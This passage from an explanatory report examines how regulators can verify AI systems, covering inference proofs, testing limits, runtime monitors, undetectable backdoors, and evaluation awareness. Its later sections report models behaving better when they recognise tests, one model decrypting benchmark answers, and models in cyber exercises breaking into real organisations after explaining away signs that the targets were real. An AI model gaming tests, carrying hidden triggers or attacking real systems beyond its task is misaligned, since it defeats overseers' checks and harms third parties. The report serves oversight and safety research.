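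### Proving a computation without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Qu, Sun and colleagues propose it in *zkGPT* as a check on providers who may be using a smaller model to save money. The power company or its supplier could prove to the regulator that a command came from the approved weights while keeping those weights secret.

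The prover first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it also commits to all the intermediate results. The model's operations become equations that these numbers must satisfy, and the verifier tests the equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation.

A random test is enough because two different polynomials (formulas built from powers of a variable) can agree at only a limited number of values. If their highest power is ten, that limit is ten. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) starts from a number system with about 2.1 billion values, so the chance that a randomly chosen value would fail to expose a wrong polynomial of this kind is at most 1 in 200 million. Real proofs use much larger sets of values and many linked tests. In practice, the test values come from a hash of the prover's own commitments, so anyone can check the proof later without having taken part.

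The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and called the overhead prohibitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a complete inference on a model of that size. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

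| Model size (weights) | What the proof covered | Time | Hides the weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | Each minute's output of 57 tokens, on an ordinary processor | 1 minute | Not stated | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) |
| 7 billion | One complete inference | 388 s | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No | Solberg |
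| 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | No | Solberg |
| 401 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each | About 220 s | Yes | Solberg |

The last row shows FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The time is calculated from the system's speed of about 111 tokens per second. Its model uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the passage, while Solberg's proof covers the whole reply.

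Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Each proof is also large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Proof systems like these work with whole numbers, so the provider has to run a whole-number version of the model. Solberg's version ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those losses are small for a chatbot, but the whole-number version now controls the breakers, so a regulator that tested the original should repeat its tests on that version and approve it instead.

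Song objects that companies want to keep running their models in ordinary arithmetic, and proposes proofs that allow for rounding. To save work, the prover covers only a random sample of the steps in each computation. The same sampling formula applies, with f now the share of the computation that is wrong. The default setting tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because Song is mainly concerned with providers who swap the whole model. That would be far too loose for a weapon, but lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work by a factor of about 6.6.

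### Proofs that take minutes and decisions that take seconds

These times are acceptable only if the decision can wait that long. A planned switching operation can usually wait two minutes, so the gateway could hold the agent's command until it had checked a proof like Solberg's, which costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At 2,200 commands a month, the company would pay about $140 a month. No proof of a large model is fast enough for the protective equipment that clears a fault.

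If the drone's camera takes 30 frames a second, its software has about 33 milliseconds for each. Its recognition model is probably much smaller than a language model, but proving a computation still takes far longer than running it. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they covered. If a vision model had a similar ratio, proving its outputs for an hour of continuous video would take about two days on a comparable data-centre processor, which a drone could hardly carry. If the drone returns, the force could limit the proofs to frames that led to a strike proposal, using inputs and commitments saved during the flight.

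Generating proofs afterwards also makes it possible to prove only a sample of answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider sends the user a commitment to the model's scores with each answer and stores about a kilobyte of data per token. It only has to prove an answer if an auditor picks it. *NanoZK* (2026) speeds up proving by splitting the proof by layer, so that many machines can work on it at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only a sampled path through the network. Committing to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the result takes the verifier about 12. That would be fast enough for a drone's video, but checking one path gives weaker evidence than proving the whole computation.

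| Method | What the prover has to provide | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning samples | Records, weights and usually the seed | Grid agent, or a drone after landing | Rare substitutions and slight retraining |
| Testing from outside | Only the ability to ask questions | Public online services | Questions that the provider recognises |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer | Closed models whose decisions can wait | Proving time and changes to the model |

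For the grid agent, rerunning the approved model on identical hardware to check every command is the best option now. This check is exact and takes little compute, and the regulator can probably insist on seeing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs become worthwhile if the supplier refuses to show the weights.

### Harmful outputs and undeclared computations

An output can come from the approved model and still be harmful. If the approved software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, a faithful rerun will repeat the mistake, and a proof will confirm that the software made it. The same happens if the camera image was false or somebody hid instructions in the input. Baker and colleagues say more generally that even when a state can verify that a model meets a technical rule, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the danger.

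The other gap is undeclared computation. The power company could run a second model on a computer in the next room and have a technician enter its commands by hand. Those outputs would never reach the agent's log, so the regulator could rerun every entry, or demand a proof for each, and find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, covering both unexplained use of known data centres and the existence of hidden ones. Network taps and complete logs help at known sites, but they help less with a drone, whose recognition model may fit on a single chip that an inspector would have no reason to look for.

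## How far testing, proof and live monitors can limit behaviour

An approved model can still do harm, so a verifier also needs evidence about how it behaves. Tests show how the model behaved in the cases tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. A runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks each action during use, can block a forbidden action whatever the model outputs.

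### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the grid agent issues n commands in a simulator, and none of them opens an unlisted breaker without approval. As when sampling outputs for a swapped model, a true failure rate of p per command gives a (1 − p)^n chance of such a clean record. The regulator wants the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

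After n trials without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 3,000 clean commands, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. The agent sends about 2,200 commands a month, so even a perfect test result is consistent with about two forbidden openings a month. Showing that there will be fewer than one a century takes about 8 million clean commands. This is practical in simulation. If each command takes ten seconds, a hundred copies of the agent would finish in about nine days, and a short program could compare every command with the list.

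Aircraft designers work to a much stricter figure, often quoted as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is a reasonable requirement, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating this failure rate takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one test machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

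Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the improvement and extrapolating. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed the first bug and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

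The outlook is better for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Decisions in service | Expected test time on one machine |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |

The drone's software processes 30 frames a second, so it belongs at the top of this table. The grid agent issues three commands an hour and belongs near the bottom, although a large model may need several seconds per decision. Butler and Finelli also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. Copies of an AI agent on rented processors are cheap, so that part of their argument is now weaker for software that people can test in simulation.

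Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To be confident of a million hours after a test of one thousand, the observer would need to have been almost that confident before the test.

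A supplier may argue that its record justifies such a belief. If its methods succeeded on all ten of its earlier products, and nobody knew anything else about the methods, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 (92%) chance of success on the next one. That is far too low when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with the supplier's record helps, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

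### The evidence from driverless cars

Self-driving cars provide the largest public test of these limits. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

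Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds millions of miles a week, so it should have passed RAND's figure of 275 million soon afterwards. Reaching that distance doesn't settle the question of deaths, because RAND's figure assumes that none occur along the way. Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

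The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than average human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo published the comparison, but outsiders can check it against crash reports that US law requires. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

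The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the others had not volunteered their mileage. A power company would create the same problem if it reported three forbidden breaker openings but not how many commands its agent had sent. IIHS also had to remove duplicates and minor scrapes by hand, and considers the present data system too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

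### When the tests stop resembling the use

All these bounds assume that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet in use. Strigini, in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees with the RAND report's conclusion and notes that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

A software update changes the system, so evidence gathered before the update may not apply afterwards. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses displaying their stop signals. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the software prioritised moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered releases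 from 20 August until 5 November 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the tens of millions of miles driven before that update provided no evidence about the fault.

Waymo had installed a corrected version in every affected vehicle by 17 November. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents from January 2026. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Strictly, n goes back to zero after every update. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because each version's total would be too small to support conclusions, and it relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

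A safety record built in one set of conditions may not apply in a new season or on a new kind of road. Waymo's crash comparison covers cities without appreciable snow and leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little to compare. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November California barred its robotaxis from state freeways (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the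 whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. Its excellent record on city streets was still accurate, but it did not cover these situations.

The grid agent faces the same difficulty. A simulator based on ten years of faults may not include an ice storm that brings down three lines at once. If it doesn't, 8 million clean commands are weak evidence of how the agent would behave in such a storm, when its behaviour matters most.

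Adversaries can undermine a test result more than bad weather does, because they look for failures. Suppose the drone's software handles 30,000 test images without proposing an ambulance as a target. The upper bound on its error rate is then one in 10,000 for images like those in the test. If an enemy finds a marking that causes the error and paints it on every ambulance, the error rate on those vehicles could approach 100%, and the test result would still be correct for the images it used. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 therefore calls for tests against adversaries who adapt. Some AI systems also recognise a test and behave better during it, so the results overstate how well they behave in use.

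### Proving something about every input

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample of test cases. Engineers specify a range for each input and a condition that the outputs must meet. A program then either proves that no inputs in those ranges lead to a violation of the condition, finds inputs that do, or runs out of time.

A toy network shows how this works. Two power lines carry loads x and y, each between 0 and 1 as a share of the line's capacity. The network calculates their imbalance in two steps:

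```
a = max(0, x - y)
b = max(0, y - x)
output = a + b
```

To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the verifier first works out how large a and b can get. Each can reach 1, so their sum appears to reach 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the claim holds for all of them, including the infinitely many that testing did not cover.

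The function max(0, …) is common in neural networks, and each use of it can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools therefore calculate the tightest bounds they can, rule out most combinations together, and split the problem into separate cases only where they have to.

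The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

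In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a solver called Reluplex to check a list of properties. One of them covers an aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching:

| Quantity | Range or condition |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Heading of the other aircraft | Almost exactly opposite |
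| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | At least 960 feet per second |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" is not the preferred advice |

The solver proved this for all 42 networks the researchers applied it to. It also found inputs that violated some other properties. These counterexamples are especially useful to a regulator, because anyone can run the network on them and see the error.

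The proof shows that the network will not advise that all is clear, but it doesn't show that a turn would come in time. At those speeds the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. Showing that they stay apart requires a model of how they move and how quickly they respond. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. The arithmetic can also differ, because many tools reason about exact numbers while real processors round them. Researchers have found inputs for which this difference invalidates a proof.

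A proof also holds for only one set of weights. This suits attestation, because the hash of those weights can serve as the reference value. Someone has to run the solver again after retraining.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, gives an idea of how large a network these tools can handle. In the rounds from 2022 to 2024, the problems ranged from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to an image classifier with 138 million. The properties for image classifiers concern only small changes to particular pictures, so the largest network did not have the broadest guarantee. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these had fewer than 100,000 weights. A grid agent built on a 32-billion-weight language model would be more than 200 times the size of the largest image classifier, and its inputs would be far harder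 to describe as ranges.

### Why "never attack a civilian" has no such statement

The ACAS Xu property can be written as a formula because distance and speed are inputs to the network. The drone's network receives an image instead. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and to prove that the software never proposes a civilian as a target, someone would have to write down which combinations of those numbers show a civilian. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it to recognise civilians without the network.

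Even a perfect description of a person's appearance would not establish whether that person may lawfully be attacked. Under the law of war, a civilian loses protection against attack while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier who surrenders gains it. Two people may look identical in an image but differ in legal status because of what they did ten minutes earlier or what they intend.

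Verifiers can prove related statements, such as that no small change in brightness will make the software classify a particular photograph of an ambulance as a target. Repeating this for 1,000 photographs would be good evidence against one kind of fragility, but it would not cover ambulances seen from other angles, in smoke or half behind a wall. Verifiers might also prove that the software never proposes a target when its confidence score is below 95%, but a network can still give a wrong answer a higher score than that.

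A contractor could truthfully advertise target-recognition software as "formally verified", but the guarantee covers only the property that was proved, over the range of inputs specified in the proof. The ministry should ask the contractor to state both exactly.

### A simple guard in front of a complex controller

It is often easier to block a forbidden action than to prove that a large model will never attempt it. Engineers have used one arrangement for this since the 1990s, called the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

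- A complex controller does the work well, but nobody can fully verify it.
- A simple backup controller does the work less well, but engineers have checked it thoroughly.
- A switching rule hands control to the backup before the complex controller can cause harm.

The rule has to act early enough for the backup to prevent an accident, for example while an aircraft can still pull up before hitting the ground. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge only while its next command would keep the system inside that set.

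For the grid agent, the monitor belongs in the switching gateway:

```
for each command from the agent:
    if it does not open a breaker       -> send it
    if the breaker is on the list       -> send it
    if a valid approval for this breaker
       is less than five minutes old    -> send it
    otherwise                           -> block it and alert a dispatcher
```

After a set number of blocked commands, for example three in ten minutes, the gateway stops accepting commands from the agent. A backup routine then leaves the breakers as they are and hands control to the dispatcher, while the ordinary protective equipment still clears faults automatically.

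An inspector can check this program far more completely than they can check the agent. With 400 breakers, two operations, and approvals that are valid, expired or missing, the program has only 2,400 combinations, so a test can try every one and the 3/n rule is unnecessary. The inspector would still have to check the clock, the signature software and what happens after a restart, but these are ordinary engineering tasks. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, though in 1993 they knew of no case where this had been done. Others have since proved much larger programs than this one correct, including seL4, an operating system kernel.

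The monitor also makes updates easier. If the promise depends only on the gateway, the company can install a new version of the agent without gathering the evidence for that promise again. The regulator has to attest the gateway's program and its list, which should rarely change, and confirm that there is no other route to the breakers.

Keeping to the list doesn't guarantee a safe result, however. Suppose only lines A and B supply a district, and both of their breakers are on the list. The agent opens A for maintenance and then opens B because of a false reading. The monitor allows both commands, and the district loses power. The designers can add a rule that the last supply line must stay closed, but the monitor then needs accurate data on the position of every breaker. Opening A alone could also overload B. If A carries 40 megawatts and B carries 35, B will have to carry about 75, and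 it may be built for only 70. To prevent that, the monitor has to calculate power flows. Each improvement makes the monitor more useful but harder to check, and with enough of them it becomes a second complex controller.

### Monitors in flight

Many American F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When almost no margin remains, it takes control from the pilot, carries out the manoeuvre and hands control back. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness or become disoriented. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding a crash, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with normal flying.

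The X-62A applies a similar idea to AI. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Exceeding a preset limit disconnects the experimental computer and returns the aircraft to its standard flight controls and a safety pilot. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 an AI agent flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

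The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. At that pace, testers could not have built up a meaningful record for each version, so the protection had to come from the limits and the pilots. Even if all 21 flights had used one version and passed without an intervention, the failure rate could still be as high as one flight in seven under the 3/n rule.

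In the X-62A, the backup is a highly trained person on board. An armed drone has nobody on board, and its radio link may be down, so its backup has to be automatic. Returning to base or holding fire is often enough. A backup is harder to design for a drone that defends a ship against missiles, because neither firing nor holding fire is always safe.

### Promises that need judgement

A monitor can enforce a promise if it can measure the relevant facts, compare them with a fixed rule and intervene in time. Many useful promises meet those conditions, but some of the most important ones don't:

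| Promise | What the monitor can compare | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| No unlisted breaker opens without approval | Breaker number, list, signature and time | Yes, if every command passes through it |
| The drone releases no weapon outside a marked area | Position and map | Yes, as long as the position is correct |
| The drone releases at most two weapons | A counter | Yes |
| An officer approves each strike | Signature and target number | Only that a signature exists, not that the officer considered the target |
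| The agent opens breakers only when the grid needs it | Voltages and loads | Partly |
| The drone never attacks a civilian | No direct measurement of civilian status | No |
| Expected civilian harm is not excessive for the military gain | Neither quantity | No |

Armed forces can replace some broad promises with narrower ones that a monitor can enforce. For example, a rule against releasing weapons within 500 metres of any hospital on an agreed map would protect many civilians. It would not protect people in a new field hospital that is not yet on the map, and an enemy could defeat it by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation, without tampering with the monitor. The rule is still worth having, as long as nobody presents it as enforcing the broader promise.

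The monitor could also be a second AI model, such as one trained to recognise civilians and veto a strike. It could catch some mistakes, but nobody can verify it as thoroughly as the breaker rule, so the evidence for it is again statistical. The ministry also cannot multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will fail. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and found that the combination was much less reliable than independent failures would imply. One reason is that an input that is difficult for one program is often difficult for the others.

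Suppose that 1% of images are difficult, and that each model misses civilians in 10% of those images and never in the rest. Each model then fails on one image in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one image in a million. But the same images are difficult for both models, so both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of images, or one in 10,000. Adding the second model therefore reduces the drone's failure rate tenfold, rather than the thousandfold expected if failures were independent.

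## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

A regulator who approves the grid agent after months of tests is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The system in the tests is the one now in use.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. Neither the system nor its maker treats a test differently from real work.
4. The test was what its organisers said it was, for example a simulation with no connection to the real grid.

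If all four premises hold, the agent should fail in use about as often as it failed in the tests. Attestation and inference verification support the first premise, and the statistical limits of testing mostly concern the second. The usual calculations assume the third.

Suppose the agent would open a forbidden breaker in a fraction q of its commands in real use, but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction r of tests. The tests then show a failure rate of only q(1 − r). After n clean trials, the 95% bound of 3/n applies to that smaller number, so:

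q < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the agent never recognises a test, 3,000 test commands without a failure put its failure rate below one in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of tests, the same result only puts the rate below one in ten. If it recognises every test, no number of tests without a failure can bound the rate.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put a portable analyser in each car and drove it through cities, along highways and over hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile.

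| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. Their software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Attestation would not have exposed this, because the cars on the road had the same software as the cars that passed.

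Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

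The engineers succeeded without reading any of Volkswagen's code. They measured the emissions that the rule limited, using their own instrument and cars that didn't come from the manufacturer. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of the same roads. But the measurements didn't establish intent, and getting an admission took another 16 months and a threat to sales.

The grid regulator could copy much of this. It could pick a week without notice and compare that week's switching records with the simulator results. If the agent asked to open an unlisted breaker once in 1,000 commands in the simulator, the regulator would expect about two such requests a month, and twenty would need explaining. The software must also get no warning of the check, so an inspector who logs in through a special account has probably spoiled it.

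Road conditions vary, so a field check needs some tolerance, which manufacturers can exploit. When the European Union introduced road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The maker could plant one, but so could a single employee or an outsider who gets material into the training data. In the drone's case, a pattern painted on a roof might make the software overlook the vehicle beside it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has raised the related fear that a supplier might secretly change a model.

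Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule in ordinary code, which investigators could eventually find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor in a neural network can be much harder to find. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first proof covers an examiner who can only put inputs to the model and see the outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption nearly all online commerce relies on. The trigger works like a valid signature, so finding an input on which the clean and altered models differ is as hard as forging one. At the usual level of security, an examiner who tried a trillion inputs a second would need about 10 billion billion years. The proof applies to any kind of classifier, but an examiner who could read the weights might notice the added machinery.

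The second result covers an examiner who also has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a problem called learning with errors is hard. Some of the newest encryption standards rely on a version of this problem. They prove the result only for simple networks trained by a method that draws the first layer at random and then keeps it fixed. The cheat tampers with the random draw, and no efficient test can tell the tampered draw from an honest one.

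Nobody has proved the second result for the large language models now in use, but the theorem rules out a scanner that works on every possible network. A supplier who offers the ministry a certificate that its model is "free of backdoors" should therefore have to say which kinds of backdoor the scan can find.

Backdoors planted by ordinary training often leave traces. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Microsoft researchers reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that they could often reconstruct an unknown trigger from the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their scanner works best when the trigger always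 produces the same output. It might therefore find a trigger that makes the drone's software ignore a target, but it is much less suited to finding one that subtly changes how the grid agent sets its priorities.

For the drone, the ministry should therefore insist on getting the weights, and preferably the training data. It could also supervise the training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a maker could prove it had trained the model as declared if the verifier supplied the random numbers or could confirm that they had been chosen at random. This would be expensive for a large model, and it can't be done for a model that has already been trained.

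### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise a test even if nobody designed it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in twelve models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether someone had created the conversation to assess an AI. If four of the five answers pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8.

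Li and colleagues then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. A model that guesses would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The twelve models got between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers beat its predecessors, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have since overtaken all of these.

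Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

These scores are not the r in the formula above, because Li and colleagues asked each model directly. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and even that assumes the models answered honestly. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in their scores. Some of the apparent skill at spotting tests may therefore be a response to writing style.

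It matters more to a regulator whether recognising the test changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, meaning that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

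*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

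A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to use a forbidden shortcut and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With the line, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The two findings may well be compatible, because the line also hinted at the purpose of the test. The experiment used a single artificial task, and its author calls the result very tentative.

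Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A regulator who saw only the score would have overestimated how well the model searches.

### Real systems mistaken for a test

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed the reverse problem. Its models were doing exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, and in a few runs they broke into the systems of real organisations.

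Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and at the time of the report Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

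| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the invented one | Acknowledged that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry, where 15 real systems installed it | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |
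| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after failing to abort an impossible task | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |

The claim that no machine in this exercise can reach the internet needs verification like any other, with the test's builder as prover and Anthropic as verifier. The claim was false, and neither company knew it. Anthropic accepts that checking every access route beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

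Before each run, testers could do a simple check by trying to contact an outside machine from inside the exercise. This would probably have revealed the direct internet connection in the Opus 4.7 incident. It might have missed the route in the Mythos 5 incident, because that model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. A device at the boundary of the exercise that blocks and records all outgoing traffic is a better safeguard, because it doesn't require anyone to anticipate every route.

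Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but it had changed its view by September. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received during its attack, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said this of about 1% during the attack.

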